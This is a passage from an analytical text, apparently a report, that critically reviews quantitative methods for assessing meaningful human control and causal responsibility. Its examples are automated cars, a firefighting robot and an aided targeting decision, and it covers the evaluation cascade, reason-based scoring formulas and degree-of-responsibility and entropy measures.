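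This example also shows how an assessor can accidentally pool knowledge. If "the manufacturer" has one row in the table, it may score 5 for understanding because of its engineers and 5 for duty because of its legal department. Even the compromise could then give a high grade when the two departments have never spoken. To avoid this, an assessor could score individuals, or look for evidence that the company combines both kinds of knowledge when it makes decisions.

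Pooling is more reasonable when people can talk to each other in time to act. A remote supervisor who understands the automation could warn a driver who is ready to brake, and the two might do as well as one person with both capacities. An engineer who left the project two years ago could not give the driver that warning.

### One good person or a sound chain

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven state the requirement in terms of "at least one person", but they also write that designing for tracing means making sure that the different people along the chain can carry out their tasks and know their responsibility. An assessor who took this literally would score each person on their assigned tasks and report the lowest score.

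The choice of rule would make a large difference after the engineer's course. The engineer meets the tracing condition, so someone could fairly answer for a crash. The driver still scores 1 for understanding and would probably not take over when the car failed to see something. The compromise gives a score of 4, while the weakest-person rule gives the driver's score of 1. An investigator who wants to know whether a responsibility gap exists has reason to look for the person with the highest score, but a regulator who wants to prevent crashes should also look at the person with the lowest.

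Drivers' lack of understanding may result from other people's neglect. Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe a focus group in which 11 Dutch driving examiners discussed driver assistance systems. The examiners thought that nobody is responsible, or feels responsible, for making sure that drivers understand what these systems do. Some doubted that lessons could teach people to monitor a car well, and thought that drivers should not be responsible for a task they cannot learn. If the examiners are right, an assessor should also score whether car dealers and licensing authorities understand their own duty, and would probably give them low scores. Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues suggest adding vehicle approval authorities, which have an important legal role in many European countries.

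### How much to trust the scores

Two raters may give the same person different scores, especially for duty. Santoni de Sio and colleagues give one set of scores for the dual-mode car and no measure of agreement between raters. A researcher could test agreement by having two people score the same cases independently and calculating a weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and gives less weight to a one-point difference than to a four-point difference.

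Agreement on the final score would not be enough, because raters can give the same score for different problems that need different remedies. One rater might give best scores of 5, 4, 2 and 5, and another 5, 4, 5 and 2. Both would report a final score of 2, but the first thinks that nobody understands the car, while the second thinks that nobody accepts responsibility for it.

Rating errors also bias the cascade's result, in a direction that depends on how many people are on the list. Suppose everyone deserves a 3 on every aspect, but raters are equally likely to write 2 or 4, and their errors are independent. With one person on the list, the final score is 4 about 6 per cent of the time, because all four ratings must be too high. With three people it is 4 about 59 per cent of the time, and with ten people more than 99 per cent, because someone will almost certainly get a 4 on each aspect.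 If the rater takes each person's lowest score first, the figures for three and ten people fall to about 18 and 48 per cent, so the effect is smaller but still considerable.

Even if every score is accurate, adding a person to the list can raise the cascade's final score but never lower it. A manufacturer could therefore improve a car's grade by listing a well-informed consultant. The assessor needs a rule for who belongs on the list before scoring anyone, and the proximity scale doesn't include one.

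Verhagen and colleagues note that the people involved or a third party could do the scoring. Self-scoring is a risky way to measure understanding, because people who misunderstand a system may not know that they do. The driver who thinks the car can see everything would probably give himself a 5. Verhagen and colleagues would rather test operators' understanding during simulated tasks, and *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* combines drivers' answers to questionnaires with measures of their behaviour. But someone still has to decide how to turn a test result into a score from 0 to 5, such as whether answering 70 per cent of the questions correctly earns a 3 or a 4.

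It is harder to test whether operators understand their own duty. Verhagen and colleagues suggest interviewing operators after the simulation and also checking how often the outcome complied with ethical guidelines for firefighting. A compliant outcome is only indirect evidence that the operator understood their duty, since it could be due to luck or to the robot.

### Experts' views of the cascade

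Before adapting the cascade, Verhagen and colleagues discussed it with five experts in an online focus group of about 90 minutes. All five had published on meaningful human control, and they came from engineering, law, human factors and computer science. Most considered the cascade a valuable first step, and none knew of a better way to quantify tracing. They thought it might miss some aspects of tracing unless users adapted it to a specific context. This is modest support, since the group was small and did not use the cascade to score a case.

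The experts rejected a pass mark. They thought the scores were too subjective, and that designers should aim for the highest score they could reach instead of a minimum. One objected that a threshold would automate a decision that a person should make using the scores as a guide.

This advice suits a designer comparing two versions of a robot. It is less useful to an authority deciding whether to allow a car on the road, because "as high as possible" does not settle whether a 2 is acceptable. If the authority decided case by case, it would still have to set a threshold, and manufacturers would not know it in advance. Verhagen and colleagues acknowledge that the experts' view conflicts with other work on meaningful human control, which discusses how much of each requirement is sufficient.

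The experts also agreed that an assessor should look at all the scores, because combining them into one removes information. Verhagen and colleagues illustrate this with two operators of the firefighting robot. The first is overloaded with information and has critical scores of 3, 3, 0 and 0. The second is inexperienced and has critical scores of 3, 3, 2 and 2. Their version of the cascade scores understanding the robot and interacting with it separately and keeps the lower of the two. The original scores might look like this (the numbers are invented, but they give the same critical scores):

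| | Operational control | Involvement | Understanding | Interaction | Duty | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overloaded operator | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Inexperienced operator | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The overloaded operator has the lower final score but only one weakness. If the designers made the robot send fewer messages and interaction rose to 4, this operator's score would go from 0 to 3. The inexperienced operator would have to improve in three ways to go from 2 to 3. An assessor who saw only the final scores might replace the overloaded operator and keep the inexperienced one, when changing the robot would have been better.

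Critical scores can be misleading in the same way. The overloaded operator's actual score for duty is 4, so her last critical score of 0 does not mean that she is indifferent to moral responsibility.

### Four properties of the whole team

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed a different list. Instead of scoring individuals, they name four properties that a team of humans and machines needs in order to be under meaningful human control:

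1. The designers specify a *moral operational design domain*, meaning the conditions under which the system may act, including the norms and values it must respect. The system stays within these limits, and people know that they must make a conscious decision if it leaves them.
2. The humans and the machine have suitable and compatible representations of one another, covering such things as their tasks, goals, abilities and limitations.
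3. The relevant people have both the ability and the authority to control the system.
4. The system's actions have an explicit link to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

All four properties are necessary, so strength in one cannot compensate for the lack of another. The cascade's minimum has the same effect. The fourth property is also close to the cascade's score for duty, but the other three add requirements that the cascade leaves out.

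The four aspects do not explicitly include authority, although a rater could define involvement to cover it. An engineer may understand a fault completely and feel responsible for it, but have no power to stop sales or recall the cars. She could score 5 for both understanding and duty, and the strict treatment of those two aspects would not reveal her lack of authority. Similarly, a passenger in a driverless taxi may know that the car is about to make a mistake but have no permission to intervene.

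The moral operational design domain also makes the surroundings part of the assessment. A driver might deserve 4 for understanding a car on a motorway and 1 for understanding it on a city street full of cyclists. Unless the assessment states where the car is supposed to operate, a rater doesn't know which score to enter. The driver and the car also each have a representation of the other. The cascade covers what the driver knows about the car, but not whether the car can detect that the driver has stopped watching the road.

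The four properties, however, are harder to measure. Verhagen and colleagues think most properties of meaningful human control remain difficult to quantify, while the cascade yields a score. The four properties give designers a more comprehensive checklist, but an assessor who wants to compare two cars would have to invent a scale for each property and then face the same choice of rule for combining the scores.

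### Conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue that oversight of an AI system is effective if the person overseeing it has enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Since one person must meet all four conditions, an assessor cannot combine an engineer's knowledge with a driver's good intentions.

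Parts of the cascade roughly correspond to causal power and knowledge, but none correspond to self-control or fitting intentions. A driver who is falling asleep may understand the car and know that he must watch the road, but be unable to do so. Another driver may understand the same things and choose to watch a film. Both could score 5 for duty on the cascade, because that score covers people's ability to understand their responsibility, not whether they act on it.

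The lists differ here partly because they have different purposes. Tracing is meant to ensure that someone can fairly answer for what a system does, and the driver who watches a film can fairly be blamed because he knew better. Sterz and colleagues want to reduce risk, and his knowledge is of little use for that if he doesn't intend to act on it. They hold that the first three conditions amount to moral responsibility, and they add fitting intentions because a responsible person can still oversee a system badly.

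An assessor could add self-control and intention to the cascade. The final score is the lowest of the aspect scores, so using six scores instead of four could only lower it or leave it unchanged. Both new aspects are also difficult to rate before a trip, because a driver's alertness may change within minutes and a driver who plans to watch a film has a reason not to tell the assessor.

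## Calculating how well the machine follows human reasons

The proximity scale puts reasons in order and the evaluation cascade scores tracing, but neither gives a number for how well a car follows people's reasons. Calvert and Mecacci (2020), in *A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving*, made an early attempt to calculate one. They describe meaningful human control as a "ratio", meaning a matter of degree. They don't think anyone could define a maximum, so the number is most useful for comparisons, such as checking whether control has risen or fallen over time.

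### Turning the two conditions into equations

Calvert and Mecacci divided tracking and tracing into parts. They then chose one situation, a level 4 car behind a cyclist on a city street, and wrote formulas for the parts they could quantify.

| Condition | Part | Treatment in the cyclist case |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Safety (a tactical reason) | Formula |
| Tracking | A short trip (a strategic reason) | Formula |
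| Tracking | Operational reasons | Assumed to be met |
| Tracking | Norms, values and law | Left out |
| Tracing | Knowledge | Formula |
| Tracing | Capacity | Formula |
| Tracing | Awareness of one's own role | Assumed to be present |

In simplified notation, the main equations are:

Control = Tracking + Tracing

Tracking = S + P

Tracing = K × C

S is the score for safety, P for promptness, K for knowledge and C for capacity. The safety score is

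S = [log(a₁g/v) + log(a₂m/v)] / b

where g is the sideways gap between the car and the cyclist, m is the car's distance from the centre line, and v is its speed. The constants a₁, a₂ and b adjust how sensitive the score is. Any result below 0 counts as 0, and any result above 1 counts as 1. The car therefore scores higher when it has more room on both sides and lower when it goes faster.

The promptness score is

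P = c₁f(T) + (1 − c₁)(v₀ − |v − v₀|)/v₀

where T is the time it takes to pass the cyclist and v₀ is the speed the driver wants. The function f(T) falls as T grows, quickly at first and then more slowly. The constant c₁, set at 0.8, determines how much time matters compared with speed.

Knowledge starts from a base of 0.4 and rises towards 1 as the car meets more cyclists. Capacity depends on how those encounters went:

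C = d₂ + (1 − d₂)(1 − qn/k)

Here k is the number of encounters so far, n is the number that went badly, d₂ is a base level and q is the influence of bad encounters. With the published settings of d₂ = 0.5 and q = 2, the formula simplifies to C = 1 − n/k, the share of encounters that did not go badly.

The car overtakes when 2KCS is greater than P. The 2 balances the two sides and has no physical meaning. P falls while the car waits, so overtaking becomes more likely. At the same level of safety, a car with more experience overtakes sooner. Suppose S is 0.5. A car with K = 0.4 and no bad encounters overtakes once P drops below 0.4. A car with K close to 1 and one bad encounter in ten overtakes once P drops below about 0.9, so it hardly waits.

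### A car that learns to overtake

In the simulation, the car met a cyclist 200 times and had up to 60 seconds to pass each time. The cyclist rode at 4 metres per second and weaved, partly at random. The car's target speed was 12 metres per second. The lane was 1.2 metres wider than the car and cyclist combined. Once the car began to overtake, it did not abort the manoeuvre. If the cyclist moved into its path, the program recorded a bad encounter and made the car leave slightly more room in future.

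As the car gained experience, it had fewer bad encounters, decided to overtake sooner and got a higher control score, while its speed stayed at 12 metres per second. Calvert and Mecacci present this as a demonstration of the method. They call many of their choices arbitrary, advise readers not to overinterpret the absolute values, and do not compare the car with one that uses another method.

Some of the improvement follows from the equations. K rises with every encounter, even a bad one, so it pushes the control score up regardless of what the car does. The car also chooses its gap and speed to maximise the tracking score, so a high score is evidence that the optimisation worked. An assessor would need a separate measure to find out whether the car served people's reasons better.

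The published settings also cannot have produced these results. The gap is never much more than a metre and the car must go faster than 4 metres per second to pass, so both logarithms in the safety formula are negative and S is always 0. A car with S = 0 would never overtake, so the program must have used different units or constants.

A more basic problem is that tracing requires a person to have the knowledge, but the knowledge in K belongs to the car, so the tracing score can approach its maximum even if no driver or engineer learns anything.

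### Why adding the conditions is risky

Because control is the sum of the tracking and tracing scores, a high score for tracking can make up for a low one for tracing. Suppose one car scores 1.6 for tracking and 0 for tracing, and another scores 0.7 for each. The first car has the higher total, 1.6 against 1.4, even though tracing is necessary for control and it scored 0. If we multiply the two scores instead, the first car gets 0 and the second gets 0.49.

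Calvert and Mecacci say they have no evidence for or against adding the two conditions, tracking and tracing, or for giving them equal weight. Yet they multiply knowledge by capacity, because knowing how to drive doesn't help someone who cannot move or give instructions. The same argument supports multiplying tracking by tracing, or taking the lower of the two as the cascade would.

### What the equations leave out

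Calvert and Mecacci leave norms, values, moral standards and the law out of the model because these are too complex. They also doubt that anyone could find stable numbers for some values, which are subjective and change over time. They plan to study these more distant reasons later and invite others to do so.

This omission limits what the score can detect. The car's preferred speed is about 43 kilometres per hour. If residents came to want slower traffic and the city lowered the limit to 30, the promptness score would still be highest at 43. The car would break the new law on every trip without losing points, and slowing down to obey it would lower the score.

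The score therefore covers only two reasons, safety and speed of travel, so an assessor should not present it as a grade for tracking in general. Even comparisons between cars are uncertain, because a car with a slightly lower score might follow the law much better.

### Scores for a policymaker, a driver and a cyclist

In the Delft dissertation *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana (2026) adds the law back into the calculation. Suryana describes the 2020 formulas as hypothetical and notes that they were not part of the control software researchers normally use for automated vehicles.

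He began by interviewing 18 experts about what an automated car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre. Their answers contained 13 categories of reasons. He derived an order of priority from a case about overtaking a cyclist, with the safety of vulnerable road users first. Traffic rules and the safety of the wider system are important but conditional, and other values count only if safety does not suffer. A car could therefore cross a line illegally if obeying the law would undermine a higher priority.

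The paper behind this chapter, *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), also used a questionnaire with videos. Respondents imagined themselves as different people affected by the car and rated how much it considered their intentions at seven moments. For one video, the questionnaire first described the car as considering the cyclist's safety and the lane rules but not the passenger's wish to reach the office on time. Some respondents may have repeated this description instead of judging the car's behaviour.

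Suryana next turned reasons into formulas. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, give each person a score that starts at 1 and falls once the car crosses a threshold:

| Whose reason | When the score falls | Formula after that point |
|---|---|---|
| Policymaker: obey the lane rules | The car crosses the centre line | e^(−0.2x), for x metres over the line |
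| Driver: avoid delay | The car has spent 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist | e^(−0.2(t − 10)), for t seconds |
| Cyclist: safety | The car is within 8 metres | e^(−0.2(8 − d)), for a distance of d metres |
| Cyclist: comfort | The car has spent 5 seconds within 8 metres | e^(−0.2(t − 5)), for t seconds |

The cyclist's overall score is safety multiplied by comfort. The paper prints the safety formula with a sign reversed, which a later paper corrects. The thresholds draw on studies of real drivers and cyclists.

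A supervising program calculates these scores continuously while the car's ordinary software plans the route and steers. If any score falls below 0.7, the program triggers replanning. The planner usually treats a forbidden lane much like an obstacle, but it can relax this restriction when it replans.

In a simulation without the supervising program, the car followed the cyclist all the way and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. When the program was running, the driver's score fell below 0.7 after 11.5 seconds. The car then crossed into the other lane, overtook the cyclist and arrived after 18 seconds. The policymaker's and cyclist's scores dropped during the manoeuvre, and all the scores returned to 1 afterwards.

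The alarm indicates that the car is neglecting someone's reason, but not whose reason should take priority. In this run, the car broke a traffic rule after the driver's patience ran out. Suryana and colleagues leave how to choose between conflicting reasons for later work.

### Choosing between four paths

Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, address that choice by scoring whole paths. Their scenario comes from a real case in which a Tesla stayed behind a cyclist where overtaking was illegal. The simulated cyclist rides at 5 kilometres per hour on a road 7 metres wide, with no oncoming traffic. The car can overtake with a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind. Each path gets a score:

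Score = B × (w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + w₃F₃)

F₁, F₂ and F₃ are the policymaker's, driver's and cyclist's scores, each averaged over the duration of the path. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1 and represent how much each person counts. The balance factor B is 1 when the weights are equal and 0 when any weight is 0.

With equal weights, the small-gap overtake scored highest and staying behind scored lowest, which is surprising for a method that includes the cyclist's safety. Averaging over time helps to explain this. Using the thresholds above, suppose a car passes the cyclist, spending 2 seconds of a 20-second trip one metre away and the rest more than 8 metres away. The cyclist's score is about 0.25 while the car is close and 1 otherwise, so the average is 0.92. If the car instead follows 7 metres behind for the full 20 seconds, the average is about 0.40. A brief danger can therefore lower the average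 less than a long annoyance, although a collision takes only a moment. An assessor could avoid this by using the cyclist's lowest safety score instead of the average.

Suryana and colleagues do not recommend breaking the law based on this result. They say that the framework reveals tensions between people's reasons, and that small changes in the weights can suddenly change which path ranks first. Weighting the driver heavily favours the small gap, weighting the cyclist heavily favours the large gap, and weighting the policymaker heavily favours staying behind.

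They report no weights that make the medium gap the sole winner. A weighted sum can exclude compromises in this way. For example, if one path scores 1 for the driver and 0 for the cyclist, and a second does the reverse, one of them will always have a weighted score of at least 0.5, whatever the weights. A third path that scores 0.45 for both would therefore never win, even though many people would think it the fairest.

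Suryana and colleagues introduced the balance factor to discourage weightings that ignore someone, but it doesn't solve this problem. For any given weights, it multiplies all four scores by the same number, so it can't put a different path first. If the cyclist's weight is 0.01, the car chooses the same path as it would without the factor. If the weight is 0, every path scores 0 and the car can't use the scores to choose.

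### Who sets the weights

Suryana and colleagues set the weights in these simulations, but they do not say which weights would be ethically right or who should choose them in a real car. If a manufacturer gave the driver so much weight that its cars routinely crossed solid lines, it would in effect overrule the lawmakers. The assessor's list of agents should therefore include whoever chooses the weights.

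The experts' order of priority is one alternative to equal weights, but it does not fit easily into a weighted sum. "Safety first" means that no amount of saved time can justify endangering a cyclist, whereas in a weighted sum, a better score for the driver can make up for a worse one for the cyclist.

Weighting the scores equally still involves unstated judgements. All the formulas use the same constant, 0.2, so each metre over the centre line lowers the policymaker's score by about 18 per cent, the same proportion by which each extra second of waiting lowers the driver's. Nobody measured whether policymakers and drivers would accept that trade-off. The policymaker's score also stays above 0.7 until the car is almost 1.8 metres over the line, although Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that a police officer might consider any crossing a violation.

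They suggest that regulators could use the framework to assess cars without seeing the manufacturer's source code, and could work backwards from a car's chosen path to the weights that might explain it. This would make some priorities easier to question. But many weights lead to the same choice, so one manoeuvre can only narrow them down.

### Matching reasons and responding to them

A car could get a perfect score without being under anyone's control, because the formulas take distances and times as inputs, not what a person currently wants. In the equations, the driver becomes impatient after 10 seconds, even if the real driver is in no hurry. A high score shows that the car's behaviour fits a model of people's reasons, but tracking also requires the behaviour to change when those reasons change.

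Suppose the law forbids overtaking on a certain road, and two cars stay behind a cyclist. Car A stays behind because its engineers never programmed it to overtake. Car B gets the current traffic rules from a digital map. The council then lifts the ban because residents have changed their minds, and overtaking is now safe and desirable.

| | While the ban applies | After the council lifts it |
|---|---|---|
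| Car A | Stays behind | Stays behind |
| Car B | Stays behind | Overtakes |

While the ban applies, both cars take the same path in the same surroundings, so any formula that uses only the path and surroundings must give them the same score. But only Car B tracks the council's reason, while Car A matches it by coincidence, like the image classifier that recognised wolves by the snow.

An assessor can tell the cars apart only by changing a reason while keeping the road scene the same. It also helps to change something that should make no difference, such as the colour of the cyclist's jacket. The assessor must decide how long to wait for a change to take effect, because a driver's signal can work within a second while a new law may need a software update. No one can test every change, so the result depends on which changes the assessor considers important.

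Suryana and colleagues took a step towards such a test when they varied the weights and found that the preferred path changed. The scoring method would therefore respond if someone entered new priorities, but the result does not show that a policymaker or cyclist has any way to enter them into a car. Responsiveness also does not establish tracing, which Suryana concludes cannot be inferred from behaviour alone.

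Control can also disappear without any change in the score. If the company that updates Car B's map went bankrupt, the council would lose its influence over the car, but the car would keep obeying the rules it already had. An assessor who looked only at the score would not find out until the rules changed again.

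## Calculating the operator's share in causing the outcome

A tracking score measures how well a car serves people, not how much any of them contributed to the car's behaviour. In the simulations of a car behind a cyclist, the policymaker had a score throughout the manoeuvre but did nothing during it. An assessor who wants to know how much difference the driver made needs a causal share.

Computer scientists have calculated a person's share in causing a single event by counting how many other things would have had to change before that person's action decided the outcome. Engineers have calculated the share over a long series of events by measuring how well the automation's output predicts the outcomes.

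### Counting the changes

A common test for causation is to ask whether the outcome would have happened without the supposed cause. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) describes an election that one candidate wins 11–0. If any one voter had switched sides, the candidate would still have won 10–1, but it would be odd to conclude that nobody's vote helped cause the victory.

They therefore build on a broader definition of causation by Halpern and Judea Pearl. Roughly, an action is a cause if the outcome would have depended on it in some changed version of the situation, provided that the changes would not have altered the outcome by themselves. If five of the voters had chosen the other candidate, the result would have been 6–5, and any of the remaining six could have reversed it. Chockler and Halpern convert the number of changes into a score:

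Degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change for the outcome to depend on the agent's action. An action that is not a cause scores 0. In the 11–0 election, k is 5 and each voter scores 1/6. In a 6–5 election, k is 0 for each of the six winning voters, so each scores 1.

Suppose a partly automated car hits a stationary van after neither the driver nor the automatic emergency brake reacted. If either could have stopped the car alone, k is 0 for both, and each scores 1. But if the car was going so fast that stopping it required both, the driver's braking would have prevented the crash only if the automatic brake had also worked, so k is 1 and the driver scores 1/2. The automatic brake scores 1/2 for the same reason.

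The pattern reverses when the operator and the system both react and the car stops. Each then scores 1/2 if either could have stopped it alone, and 1 if both were needed.

### Why the scores do not add up to one

The table adds a third case, in which a remote supervisor could have triggered the same braking as the automation. The driver had to brake, and either the automation or the supervisor also had to, but none of them did.

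| What would have prevented the crash | Driver | Automatic brake | Supervisor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking by either the driver or the automation | 1 | 1 | – | 2 |
| Braking by both the driver and the automation | 1/2 | 1/2 | – | 1 |
| Braking by the driver and one of the other two | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.5 |

The total can also be less than one. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. On one version of the calculation, Suzy scores 1/2 and Billy scores 0.

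The manufacturer can therefore score above 0 even when the driver scores 1, whereas a jury's percentages of fault must add up to 100. An assessor could turn the scores into shares by dividing each one by the total. But the driver's share would then be 1/2 in both of the first two rows, and the assessor could no longer distinguish a driver who could have prevented the crash alone from one who could not.

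The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, has the same drawback. It averages what each player adds over every order in which the players could join, and the players' shares always add up to the total. Here it would again give the driver 1/2 in both rows. Chockler and Halpern mention it because their own score has a different weakness. Their score gives 1 both to the only voter in a 1–0 election and to each of the hundred winning voters in a 100–99 election. If we hold the losing votes fixed, the Shapley value gives 1 to the single voter and 1/100 to each of the hundred.

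Chockler and Halpern also suggest giving people different weights. In their example, one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch and another dumps 100 pounds. The porch collapses because it can bear only 999 pounds. They write that each person scores 1/2, and that weights would give the person with the larger load a higher score. By their own definition, however, each person scores 1, because the porch would have held with only one of the loads. Weights make no difference here because nothing else would have had to change (k is 0). They do matter when something else would have had to change, but someone would have to justify them. For example, if both the driver and the automatic brake had to act, and the driver has a weight of 3 and the brake a weight of 1, the driver scores 3/4 instead of 1/2.

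### Choices that change the count

The score depends on how finely the assessor describes the situation. In the second row of the table, the automation counts as one thing that would have had to be different. If investigators instead list three separate faults in it, all of which would have had to be fixed, k becomes 3 for the driver and the driver's score falls from 1/2 to 1/4, although nothing about the crash has changed. Similarly, a manufacturer's lawyers could lower its score by persuading the assessor to treat the driver's inattention, late reaction and weak braking as three separate failures.

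The assessor must also decide which imagined changes are reasonable. Suzy scores 1/2 only if the assessor assumes that Billy's rock could not have missed. If the assessor is willing to imagine that it missed, she scores 1. The same choice affects a driver's score when the car gives a warning one second before the crash, too late for anyone to react. The driver scores 1 if the assessor imagines them braking in time anyway. If the assessor rules this out, they have to imagine an earlier warning first, which gives the driver 1/2.

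The calculation also requires deciding whose actions to include. The owner of the van could have parked elsewhere, so that decision also scores 1, even if it was ordinary. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a more refined definition of causation that incorporates what is normal or typical, because people consider this when they pick out causes.

People also seem to care whether a cause is human, which doesn't affect the formula's result. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked participants about chains of events in which an AI system helped to cause harm. When the human and the AI swapped roles, participants consistently judged the human to be more of a cause, even when both performed the same action. Participants also judged the developer to be highly causal, despite its distance from the harm.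 This reduced how much they attributed to the user, but not to the AI. Under Chockler and Halpern's formula, if the harm required the user, the AI and the developer, each would score 1, and adding the developer would not change the user's score.

### What the driver believed

An assessor who knows the facts calculates the degree of responsibility from them, regardless of what the agent knew. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. After they all fire, the marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but each marksman has a *degree of blame* of 1/10.

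To calculate the degree of blame, the assessor lists the situations that the agent considered possible before acting. The assessor then finds the agent's degree of responsibility in each, multiplies it by the probability the agent gave to that situation, and adds the results.

Suppose the driver notices the van and leaves the braking to the automation. She thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the automation will miss the van, in which case her own braking would make the difference. Otherwise, she expects the car to stop without her. Her degree of blame is

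0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2

If she could have stopped the car alone, her degree of responsibility for the crash is still 1. Now suppose she also thought there was a 30 per cent chance that the car would stop only if she and the automation both braked, and that neither was going to. Her degree of blame would rise to 0.2 + 0.3 × 1/2, or 0.35.

Using people's actual beliefs can reward ignorance, because a driver who was certain that the automation would see everything would have a degree of blame of 0. Chockler and Halpern point out that a court may instead ask what someone should have believed. In their example, a patient with high blood pressure dies from a drug's side effects, which were well documented but unknown to the doctor. Similarly, if the manual warned that the automation often misses stationary vehicles, an assessor might decide that a careful driver would have put the chance of a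 miss at 60 per cent, which would make the driver's degree of blame 0.6.

A third method uses what people know after the event. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a farmer whose insecticide spraying raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20 to 30 per cent. If the neighbour catches a cold, the chance that the spraying caused it is 10 in 30, so the farmer's degree of blame is 1/3. An assessor could treat a design decision the same way. If leaving out a camera that checks the driver's attention raised the rate of one kind of crash from 20 to 30 per million trips, the manufacturer's degree of blame for one such crash would be 1/3, assuming that the omission never prevented a crash.

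The exact formula for responsibility matters more when responsibility is averaged. Without averaging, any formula that falls as k rises would rank actions in the same order, and Chockler and Halpern do not argue that only 1/(k + 1) is suitable. Suppose one driver is sure that the car will stop only if she and the automation both brake, and expects neither to brake. Another driver believes there is a 40 per cent chance that her braking alone would stop the car, and that otherwise she has no responsibility. Their degrees of blame are 0.5 and 0.4. If the formula were 1/(k + 1)², they would be 0.25 and 0.4, and the second driver would be more to blame.

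Despite its name, the degree of blame leaves out intentions. A driver who hoped to hit the van would get the same score as a lazy driver with the same beliefs. Chockler and Halpern say that moral judgements would also need to consider what else people could have done and what would have happened if they had.

### Predicting the result from the automation

Chockler and Halpern's score requires a known event. A designer who is choosing between two warning systems has to think about thousands of events that have not happened yet. For this purpose, Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure based on entropy, which is the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. The entropy of a variable Z is

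H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of each value that Z can take. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certainty has an entropy of 0. Douer and Meyer define the human's causal responsibility as

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

The variables are:

- Z, the action that the human and the automation together finally carry out, such as braking or not braking
- Y₁ to Yₘ, the automation's measurements of its surroundings
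- Yₐ, the automation's analysis, which gives a probability to each possible state of the surroundings
- Yₛ, the action that the automation selects

The numerator is the uncertainty about Z that remains when we know everything about the automation's part. The human therefore scores 0 if the automation completely determines Z, and 1 if Z is independent of the automation.

The formula is simpler for a system that only gives advice, because the operator's choice X is always the action carried out. If Y is the advice, then

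Resp(Z) = H(X | Y) / H(X)

Suppose a system advises "brake" in half of all cases and "continue" in the other half, and the operator goes against each kind of advice 10 per cent of the time. The two actions are equally likely, so the entropy of the action, H(X), is 1 bit. Once we know the advice, the remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. Dividing this by H(X) gives the operator a share of about 0.47.

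| How often the operator departs from the advice | Score |
|---|---|
| Never | 0 |
| 1 per cent of the time | 0.08 |
| 10 per cent | 0.47 |
| 50 per cent | 1 |
| 90 per cent | 0.47 |
| Always | 0 |

The score measures how much influence an operator has, not whether the operator uses it well. An operator who ignores the system's advice and tosses a coin departs from it half the time and gets the highest possible score. An expert who is always right, working with a system that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, departs from its advice only when it is wrong and scores 0.47. An operator who always means to follow the advice but presses the wrong button 10 per cent of the time also scores 0.47.

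The measure also misses some kinds of influence. An operator who always does the opposite of what the system advises scores 0, because the advice predicts her choice perfectly. A driver who never looks at the warnings but always brakes correctly also scores 0 if the warnings are always correct, because the measure cannot distinguish agreeing with the automation from copying it.

The model counts all the uncertainty that the automation leaves as the human's contribution. Douer and Meyer assume that the system has no internal random noise. In a real car, an occasional brake fault would make the result harder to predict from the automation, and so could raise the driver's score. The model does not measure designers and regulators separately, so a low score for the driver does not show which of them had more influence.

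### When the machine is better than the operator

Douer and Meyer applied the model to a simplified autonomous weapon, which classifies objects as targets or non-targets. The operator has some independent information and makes the final decision. They assumed the operator is perfectly rational and knows how accurate the automation is. They described the ability of both the operator and the automation by *sensitivity*, a standard measure of how well a person or machine can tell two kinds of object apart.

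The operator scored below 0.2 when the automation's sensitivity was more than twice hers, and close to 0 when it was more than three times hers. When their sensitivities were equal, she scored between 0.4 and 0.6 if both were high, and between 0.6 and 0.8 if both were low, because a rational operator has less reason to follow poor advice even if her own judgement is no better.

The operator's score also rose when the automation's priorities differed from the operator's. When the automation had three times the operator's sensitivity but recommended attacking far more or far less readily than the operator would, the score rose from below 0.1 to between 0.4 and 0.5. The operator could no longer rely on the advice because it was based on a different judgment of which mistakes were worse.

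Douer and Meyer conclude that requiring a human "in the loop" can be misleading, because someone with the final decision may still contribute very little to the outcome. They also find that an operator who must approve each attack can have the same score as one who can only veto it. But this result doesn't account for how long the operator has to decide, which matters a great deal in a car. A driver can take as long as she likes if the car waits for her approval before overtaking, but she may have only a second or two if she has to veto it.

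### Calculated, observed and felt responsibility

Real operators are not perfectly rational. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) compared the model's predictions with what people did and how responsible they felt. In the first experiment, 60 students acted as quality inspectors in a factory. They saw rectangles of different heights and had to decide whether each was an intact or defective item. Defective items were taller on average, but the heights of the two groups overlapped. A red or green square showed how an automated system had classified the item.

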